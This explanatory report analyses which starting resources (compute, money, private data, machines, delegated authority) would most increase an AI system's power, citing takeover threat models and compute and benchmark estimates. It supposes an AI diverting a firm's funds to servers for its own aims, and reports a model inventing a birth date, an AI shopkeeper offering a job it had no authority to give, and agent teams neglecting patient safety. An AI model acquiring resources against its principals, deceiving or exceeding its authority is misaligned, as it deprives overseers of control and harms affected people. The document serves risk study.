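# Which starting resources matter most for AI power: compute, money, data, machines or authority

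## What counts as a starting resource, and how can resources be compared?

What an AI system can achieve depends on its abilities and its resources. A starting resource is an asset that the system can use before it tries to gain more power. The main candidates are computing chips, money, private data, machines, authority that people have granted, and an audience. An AI system that gained great power, for itself or for the people running it, would have to start with some of these, and its developers and their customers decide which ones to give it.

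Most work on how humans might lose control of AI has focused on what AI systems are able to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no consensus on which abilities would make a system dangerous, or at what level. The report proposes looking outside the system, at the tools it can use and the permissions that come with them, because people can already inspect and restrict these.

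### Power and the assets behind it

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Money is the obvious example, since a hospital and a smuggler can both use it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formalises power similarly, as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical version in 2021 that averages how well an agent could do across a range of possible goals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a higher average does not mean a gain on every goal. For example, a driver who sells a snowplough for cash can do more things than before, but cannot clear the road tonight.

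A decisive strategic advantage is at the far end of the scale. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world despite opposition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the lead required depends on the circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the holder might have to withstand every present and future attack. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on such a lead. Humans could lose power to many AI systems at once, none of which rules the others, so a resource can matter a great deal without bringing any single system close to world domination.

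A trained model is software, and many instances of it, called copies, can run at once. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. That question is hard for law but matters less for counting resources, because every copy needs compute (computing capacity) to run.

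To affect the physical world directly, an AI needs actuators, which are machines that turn a signal into physical action, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a valve. The AI also has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for and has its access through. Delegated authority is permission to act or decide in the name of a person or institution.

Access to a tool is different from permission to use it. In an example from *The Loss of Control Playbook*, an AI can reach a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish. An AI with permission but no connection to the site couldn't publish either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers access and permissions together with criticality, the importance of the systems an AI touches.

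For example, a shipping firm might run an operations AI with enough compute for 10,000 copies. The AI has a purchasing limit of 5 million dollars, access to staff email, control of 2,000 warehouse robots, and the right to instruct carriers, the outside companies that move the firm's freight. The firm is the principal and the robots are actuators. The purchasing limit and the right to instruct carriers are delegated authority. The email provides both private data and a way to reach people. The AI owns none of these resources, and the firm can take any of them back.

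### An AI's own aims and other people's

The value of these assets depends on whose aims they serve. The owner of the shipping firm could already instruct carriers before she had an AI, so giving the AI that right does little more than save her some time. For an AI pursuing its own aims, the same right might be the only way to move anything out of the warehouse. Compute, by contrast, can be worth more to the owner. She already has a bank account, a legal identity and a staff, and 10,000 copies of the AI give her a workforce she could never have hired. An AI with the same copies and nothing else would still lack most of what she started with.

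Sienicki and Sienicki write that a person's capability with AI help depends on what the person can do unaided, what the AI can do, and what outside access the two have. Any claim about how much the AI adds therefore needs a baseline, which is the same person, or a similar one, working with ordinary tools. A government and a lone fraudster would get very different amounts of extra power from the same system.

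Safeguards differ as well. An AI that follows instructions perfectly offers no protection when the instruction itself is harmful. An AI working against its principal may lose everything once somebody notices, a risk the principal does not face. The two cases can also mix. A firm might widen its AI's authority a little every quarter to save money, until nobody on the staff could do the work without it.

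### Where the list of candidates comes from

Bostrom's sixth chapter is an early source for the list, though it is a list of abilities. An online reading-group summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, sets out six "cognitive superpowers" and their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for improving the system's own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
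- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for taking hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He treats assets mostly as things that a sufficiently able system would acquire.

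The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the summary quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligent machine and humans to a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if an elephant and a mouse were the better comparison. Ability may still matter if Davis is right, but something else could determine how much power a given ability brings, and assets are a good candidate.

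Carlsmith's list is closer to a list of assets. He names eleven factors and mechanisms: capability enhancement, secrecy, hacking, compute, financial resources, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, technology development, coordination and destructive capacity. Several are again abilities, but the entries on compute, money, machines and labour are mostly about ways to get and use an asset. Compute, for instance, lets a system run more copies, run them faster or train new systems. Carlsmith also says the amount of money an AI could control depends partly on its starting position. He offers the list partly to show how many constraints an AI seeking power would face in getting it.

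| Starting resource | Nearest entry in Carlsmith's list | In the shipping firm |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Compute | Capacity for 10,000 copies |
| Money | Financial resources | 5 million dollar purchasing limit |
| Private data | None of its own | Staff email |
| Machines | Automated infrastructure | 2,000 warehouse robots |
| Delegated authority | None of its own | Right to instruct carriers |
| Audience | Social influence | Staff and carriers who read its messages |

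More recent work helps to fill the two gaps, private data and delegated authority. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sorts power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds, and treats AI as a possible holder of all five alongside states, enterprises and people. Epistemic power is exercised through knowledge and data. Whoever holds data can gain market intelligence, influence over which evidence policymakers see, and information for military targeting, so data belongs on the list as a separate resource.

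Sienicki and Sienicki treat authority separately from resources. They describe effective power as depending on cognitive capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination, within a surrounding set of institutions and controls. They give no formula, and they do not assume that more of any one factor always means more risk. Still, separating the factors makes it possible to compare assets by holding the AI's ability fixed, changing one asset and seeing what difference it makes.

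### Four tests for comparing assets

The most direct way to compare resources is to measure how much the result improves when one increases and the others stay the same. This often depends on which resource is the bottleneck, meaning the one whose shortage limits the result no matter how much there is of the others. Suppose a bakery has two bakers who together can shape 60 loaves an hour, and one oven that can bake 40. A third baker adds nothing because the oven still limits output to 40. A second oven raises output to 60, and then the bakers become the bottleneck. Whether ovens matter more than bakers therefore depends on how many of each the bakery already has.

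The shipping firm has the same problem. Even if every robot needed its own copy, 8,000 of the 10,000 copies would be left over, so doubling the compute would not move more boxes. The additional copies might be useful for planning or correspondence, but only if there were enough of that work to do.

Resources also differ in how easily they can replace one another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the robots broke down, the AI could spend part of its purchasing limit on temporary workers, so money can partly replace machines. Money may also buy more compute, but an AI with no compute can't run, however many robots or how much email access it has.

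An asset also adds less to an AI's starting position if the AI could easily acquire it later, for example by renting it in an afternoon. Carlsmith notes that compute may be both widespread and in high demand in an economy full of AI, and that a chip factory costs billions of dollars. How easily an AI could acquire compute therefore depends heavily on whether it rents existing chips or manufactures new ones. The carriers' habit of acting on the AI's instructions can't be bought and might take years to build.

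The last test is how securely the AI holds the resource. A manager at the shipping firm could cut the purchasing limit to zero by changing a setting, but it would be harder to take back knowledge the AI had already gained from the email. Visibility also affects security. Carlsmith observes that manufacturing and scientific work can require infrastructure that other people will notice.

An asset can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, the shipping AI cannot replace its compute, but more compute would add little, and the firm could switch off the compute the AI already has.

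### When extra options help

Sienicki and Sienicki give a precise but narrow version of the claim that an AI is always better off with more resources. Suppose an agent gains new plans while every old plan remains available, at no extra cost and with the same expected value. The best result the agent can expect to attain cannot fall, because it can ignore the new plans. For example, a dispatcher with five carriers to choose from loses nothing when a sixth offers its services.

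The result does not guarantee an improvement, since the sixth carrier may be worse than the other five. It also does not show that a real AI system would find the best plan in the larger set. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to information. An agent can always ignore free information, so receiving it removes no options. But the paper also notes that most choices involve trade-offs, in which taking one action closes off possibilities that another would have left open.

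Acquiring a resource usually takes time and uses up other resources, and it can provoke a response. If the shipping AI spent $4 million on servers for its own purposes, it would have $1 million left for everything else. It could run several thousand more copies of itself, but they would have no robots to direct. The purchase would also appear in the firm's accounts. A finance manager who asked what the servers were for might suspend the AI's purchasing authority, then its email access, and then its control of the warehouse.

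## How many AI workers does a given amount of compute provide?

Many accounts of AI power put compute first because it determines how many copies of an AI can run, how fast they work and how long each can spend on a problem. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares compute to oil, which is also scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful to both businesses and armies. The essay adds that people may be able to turn compute directly into many kinds of mental work as AI agents improve.

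If so, a stock of chips is also a workforce, and a simple division gives its size:

number of workers = compute available for running models ÷ compute needed to run one worker

Researchers call the compute used to run AI systems inference compute, to distinguish it from training compute. They usually measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The compute needed per AI worker is harder to measure, because there is no agreed definition of one AI worker.

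### Three counts of the same chips

In October 2025, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated how many AI workers OpenAI could run. It began by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A token is about three-quarters of a word.

OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 H100s for running models. Epoch assumed that the chips would reach only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed, and estimated that they could perform about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch checked this against an estimate based on usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software, the total was about 20 trillion tokens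 a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

The number of workers then depends on what one worker gets through in a day.

| One worker's day | Amount per worker | Workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 380 words a minute for 8 hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on software tasks that take people 8 hours | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
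| The computation of a human brain | 10^15 operations a second | About 100,000 |

The software figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Epoch combined the human-thought and software counts into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It mentioned the brain count only for comparison, because some earlier authors had used it.

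The counts disagree because they measure different things. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 30,000 tokens an hour, so GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person to do an hour of programming. But Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need.

The brain count is so low because a brain seems to do much more computation per word. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, each token of human thought takes about 120 trillion operations, at least 200 times what GPT-5 uses. The method also assumes that brains work all day, and assuming eight-hour shifts instead would triple the result to about 350,000. This is the weakest of the three methods because nobody knows how fast the brain computes, and a model doesn't have to work the way a brain does.

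The software count is the most useful for judging what an AI could get done, because it starts from finished work. But it covers only software tasks that GPT-5 could complete. If each of the shipping firm's 10,000 copies produces tokens at the pace of human thought for eight hours a day, the firm gets 2.4 billion tokens a day. Based on GPT-5's record with software, those tokens would do the work of 300 to 3,000 people.

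The figure of 7 million workers for OpenAI also rests on Epoch's estimate of the tokens from chips that were already serving customers, so using those chips for another project would have meant taking them away from customers. An AI pursuing its own aims would start with the share of chips its principal had assigned to it.

### More copies or faster ones

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory. If hundreds of copies share a chip, it can read the parameters once to produce the next token for all of them. But each copy also needs memory for the text it has read so far, and adding copies makes each one wait longer for its next token.

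*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) considers an example in which 1,000 specialised chips, of a kind he expected in 2027, run a model with 10 trillion parameters. If the chips run as many copies as fit in their memory, they run 440,000 at 45 tokens a second each. If they are set up for speed, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

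Running fewer, faster copies can be worthwhile when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof. If the shipping AI has 5,000 separate invoices to check, it would do better with many slow copies.

Long inputs also reduce the number of workers that a given amount of compute can support. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled the output of all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens, which is common when an agent works on a large software project, they could produce only 500 million. A worker that has to process a whole project at once can therefore use as much capacity as 40 workers that answer short questions.

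### The count at the end of 2026

Epoch's October 2025 figures are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models, which suggests about 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference, almost double the figure used to estimate 7 million workers.

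Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Fourfold growth gives about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and half of that is roughly seven times the inference compute in the original estimate. Scaling that estimate by the same factor gives a median of about 50 million workers and an interval of roughly 3 million to 2 billion. This crude update assumes that current models use as much compute per token and as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, and either could have changed a lot.

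Google's models processed about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, and by May 2026 Google was reporting 1.2 billion a second, or about 100 trillion a day. For all providers together, Epoch AI cites an estimate of 5 billion a second, or more than 400 trillion a day. These totals probably include text that models read as well as text they write. If Google's models read eight tokens for every one they wrote, they wrote only about 11 trillion of the 100 trillion, and dividing these totals by a worker's daily output would give far too many workers.

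Demand for AI computation is growing faster than supply. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while its rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a single month, which Epoch converts to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. By the software measure, that is at most about one digital worker per employee. With demand growing this fast, an AI company is unlikely to have millions of idle AI workers.

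### Two forecasts, checked

Holden Karnofsky made a well-known version of the population argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities could be enough to defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. Earlier writers had mostly worried about machines far more intelligent than people.

He based his arithmetic on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used the brain as a guide to how much compute human-level AI would need. He assumed that the first such system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train and need 10^14 operations a second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The company that trained the system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That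 number equals 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces.

Karnofsky treated this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He also expected that a population of this size could find ways around its lack of bodies.

Karnofsky's central mechanism still holds. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy, so a company that can afford the training can also afford to run a very large number of copies. But the quantities are still much smaller than the ones he described. At the 2025 rate of 10^25 operations a day, OpenAI's inference chips would need about 270 years to perform 10^30 operations. At 10^14 operations a second per copy, they could have run about 1.2 million copies around the clock.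 This gap doesn't refute Karnofsky, because he was describing 2036 and OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling every year.

AI has also developed more gradually than in his simplified story, in which a single human-level system arrived all at once, with an enormous workforce available on the first day. Companies have sold access to partly capable models for years, and the models have become more capable while already in use. People have had time to build habits and safeguards around them, but also to give them more to do.

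Dean's figures are the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about the arrival of superhuman AI. They have been close so far. Dean expected about 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of the year, with perhaps 16 million in operation. Dean expected 40 million in 2026, but Epoch expected the stock to roughly triple again, which would take it well above that.

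In Dean's table, the leading company runs 600,000 copies for AI research in the last quarter of 2027, each producing 430 tokens a second. His summary instead gives about a million copies at 50 times the speed of human thought. The table's figures work out to about 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than the 19 trillion Epoch estimated for OpenAI in 2025. The forecast is so dramatic because of the quality of each token, as Dean assumes that the copies will by then be far more capable than any human researcher.

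Recent evidence also bears on that assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) interprets the result as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

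### Train once, deploy many

Unlike money spent on training a surgeon, which improves only that surgeon, money spent on training an AI model improves every copy the company runs. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property and argues that it gives compute increasing returns, meaning that twice the compute yields more than twice the output.

The argument needs two assumptions. Let T be the compute spent on training and I the compute spent on running the model. The first assumption is that, for a given model, twice as many copies do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I. The other is that training and running can replace each other. A developer can cut training compute by a factor of x and keep output the same by raising inference compute by a factor of x^c, for example by letting the model think for longer or try several answers. Together these imply that

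output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch's earlier work suggests that c is about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, a company that doubles only the compute it uses to run its model doubles its output. If it also doubles its training compute, output quadruples, although total compute has only doubled.

The formula can't hold indefinitely. Extra training can replace computation spent running the model, or the reverse, only over a range of a few factors of ten. At some point more training stops improving performance on a given task, and even an ideal model must do some computation to produce a token. The quadrupling also measures output at fixed prices, and a large increase in work could lower what each piece earns. But Epoch shows that increasing returns require this trade-off between training and running only over a limited range, so they could continue through several doublings of compute.

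If c is 1, two companies with equal stocks of compute would produce twice as much in total by pooling them as by working separately. A large stock is therefore worth more per chip than a small one. The holder's ability to train models matters just as much, because an AI that can only launch more copies of itself gets a proportional return, however many chips it has. To get the larger return, it would also have to train a better model or persuade someone else to.

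### What more copies cannot supply

Epoch's headcount applies only to tasks that a model can already do. METR measures this ability with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about one hour. Horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

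This kind of progress can change the value of a workforce more than extra chips do. If a model can handle only an hour of work at a time, somebody has to split a three-day job into pieces and fit the results back together. A model that can handle the whole job needs much less supervision.

More copies can make up for unreliability when answers are quick to check. If each copy succeeds half the time and attempts are independent, five copies have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Copies of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, though, so the real gain is likely to be smaller, and there is no gain on tasks that no copy can do.

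Checking is also much harder for some kinds of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extra copies may help especially little with this kind of work, because someone still has to recognise the good answer among thousands. A company with 50 million digital workers might have plenty of programmers but still lack good judgement about what to build.

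*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changed after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

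Some AI workers also need compute to do their work. AI researchers have to run experiments, which compete for the same chips that run the researchers. Dean therefore projects that the leading company in late 2027 will spend only 6% of its compute on running AI researchers and 35% on their experiments. Additional researchers would mostly be waiting for compute to run experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest form of this bottleneck, since extra labour did help. He still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress later.

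### Agents in teams

Epoch's formula assumes that a thousand copies do a thousand times the work of one. People on a team have to divide the work, share information and notice problems that no one's job covers, and teams of AI agents have some of the same difficulties.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model). In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to trade off safety against cost.

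The teams gave much less weight to safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But the gap was not reliably wider for more capable models, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

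Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. In the teams, each programmer wrote one module, and often nobody tested the finished program on real cases. Agents that noticed a problem were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's code reliably fixed this. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change any part of it.

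The experiment provides little evidence about how much work a team can do, because its goals conflicted, so a program that missed more patients also saved more money. It does show that nine copies of a model can make a different decision from one copy, even when they all cooperate. Anyone who scales up from one well-tested agent to thousands therefore can't assume the group will behave the same way. The remedy also required few resources, which suggests that good organisation could recover some of what a large AI workforce loses through poor coordination, whoever the workforce serves.

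### Who controls the chips

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total, largely because it designs its own chips.

The companies that train the leading models often use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) traces where each developer gets its compute.

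| Developer | Compute used at end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The ranking at the top is uncertain because Google doesn't publish DeepMind's share of its compute. The true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

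The five developers together probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 15 to 20%. Much of the rest ran other companies' models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Any one developer's headcount is therefore a small part of what the world's chips could support, but the share is growing. Epoch AI calculated that if the top two began with 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would use about 80% within five years.

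Control is more concentrated by country. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China had 15%, according to IAPS. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply.

Developers that need chips quickly may have to get them from a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI, now part of SpaceX.

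## What can an AI do with money, and what gets in the way of spending it?

Money looks like the most flexible starting resource, since it can buy or rent so many of the others. Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 because it had the money and its rival was willing to deal with it. With its purchasing limit of 5 million dollars, the shipping firm's AI could hire temporary staff, rent chips, lease forklifts or pay a customs lawyer for advice. It could also sponsor the local football club, which might win the firm some goodwill when it next wants to extend the warehouse.

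An AI can also save money until it finds out which resource is its bottleneck, whereas it can't save an unused hour of compute for later. But all of this assumes somebody will take the AI's money.

### From a balance to a purchase

Banks ask new customers for a passport or another government document, and card networks ask businesses for a legal registration and a tax number. AI systems have no legal personhood, so they have none of these. Xu (2026) adds in *The Agent Economy* that setting up a company around an AI doesn't solve the problem, because the company still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

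An AI therefore spends through an account in somebody else's name. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI called Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reported that their legal employer is Andon Labs, the AI testing company behind the shop, which also guarantees their pay. This arrangement adds no burden for a principal such as a firm, which already has accounts. An AI pursuing its own aims would need a person or company to sign every lease and pay every wage on its behalf.

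The account holder can also set limits. When Anthropic had an AI run a small office shop, it gave the AI no access to a payment interface, so that the AI would have to check with a human before each purchase (*Project Vend*, 2025). A rule like this limits speed as well as spending. If a manager can review 20 purchases an hour, the AI can make at most 20 an hour, even if it can plan 1,000.

Even a sign-up form can be an obstacle for an AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes a December 2026 test in which three leading models ran real online businesses. When some websites asked for a date of birth, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf.

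Some sellers scrutinize the buyer more than the payment. Many companies that make DNA to order screen both the customer and the sequence. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the government and cannot legally tell the customer. An unusual buyer could therefore complete a purchase without knowing that it had triggered an investigation.

Other goods are scarce. Electricity companies have had to wait two years or more for large power transformers. A buyer who offers double the price may move up the queue, but the factories still make the same number of transformers that year, so another buyer waits longer.

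Some things, including public office, aren't for sale. Michael Bloomberg spent about a billion dollars of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. Money can pay for advertising and lobbying, but voters and officials still decide who holds office, and bribing them is a crime.

### Payment systems for AI agents

Ordinary payment systems are designed for purchases made by a person. Several companies have built systems for AI buyers, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names two of them, AP2 and x402.

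Google announced AP2 in September 2025. It relies on mandates, digital instructions that the user signs cryptographically. If the user is present, she approves the exact basket and its price. If she will be away, she signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline. Her signature gives the seller evidence that she authorised the purchase.

With x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched the same year, a website can respond to an agent's request with a price, and the agent then pays in digital currency. This suits very small purchases. Xu points out that card processors charge a minimum of about $0.30, which is 300 times the price of a $0.001 call to an AI model.

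A mandate makes it safer to let an AI spend money, but it removes much of the freedom to choose what to buy, which is part of what makes money useful. Suppose the shipping firm signs a mandate for 40 pallets at up to $15 each. Its AI can then spend up to $600 on pallets but can't use that money to hire a lawyer. Xu would go further and let agents hold funds themselves on blockchains, where a cryptographic key replaces an identity document. That would remove the bank's identity check but not the landlord's or the employer's, and agents could buy only from sellers who accept those funds.

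### Completing paid work

An AI that starts with little money might be able to earn more. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of this, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. Each project includes the original instructions, the files needed and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared the AI's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

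In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) put the figure at 16.1% in July 2026. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model and 17.9% to 21.3% for the three others it listed. The best success rate therefore rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, although more than half of the rise came from a single model.

The index leaves out much of a freelancer's job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed conversation with a client, and work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. Brand and Burnham (2026) warned in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks like those in the index are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions. The freelancers who supplied the projects had also found the clients, agreed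 the prices and worked out what the clients wanted.

At a success rate of 41.3%, almost six projects in ten fail. A human freelancer with that record would soon have trouble getting hired. An AI could improve its record by turning down jobs it was likely to fail, if it could identify them.

### The break-even condition

An AI can complete paid work and still lose money. Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent to fund itself as

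expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

All the terms cover the same period, such as a week. Inference is the cost of running the model, tools the cost of outside services, cloud the cost of rented computing and storage, and retries the cost of failed attempts.

The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate of whether an AI could earn more than its tokens cost. Suppose an AI takes on a $200 project, succeeds 41.3% of the time and gets paid only when it succeeds. Its expected revenue is about $83 per attempt. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so $83 would buy about 2 million tokens and leave nothing for other expenses. If the project would take a human 11.5 hours, an AI using tokens at the rate GPT-5 did on software tasks would need between about 1.2 and 11.5 million, which would cost $46 to $460. The average result per attempt would therefore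 be somewhere between a $37 profit and a $377 loss.

The token figures come from a different model and a different kind of work, so this is only a guide to the scale. But it does show that whether an AI can support itself depends about as much on the price of tokens as on its success rate. A company that runs the model on its own chips doesn't have to pay the customer's price.

Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measured revenue and running costs together. They cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post, and another system that can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week without breaks. A system with that revenue and that running cost would clear about $32 a week.

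Their list has no separate entry for finding customers, which was a large expense in the real businesses described below. An agent that meets the condition still runs on a particular host, or through an account tied to somebody's identity, and it stops if the host shuts it down, whatever its balance.

### AI shopkeepers

Anthropic's office shop was an early test of an AI managing money over months. It began in 2025 as a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

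Claudius lost money, mostly through bad judgement. Anthropic reports that a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it said it would end the discounts but brought them back within days.

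The second phase used newer models and better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the second AI tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

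People still had to step in. Claudius offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. Both AIs were ready to agree to a contract on the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When Anthropic moved the experiment to a newspaper's office, the AI started with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

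Models have done much better in simulated shops. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, pays $2 a day for the location and deals with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and refund demands. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, an average final balance of $15,515.

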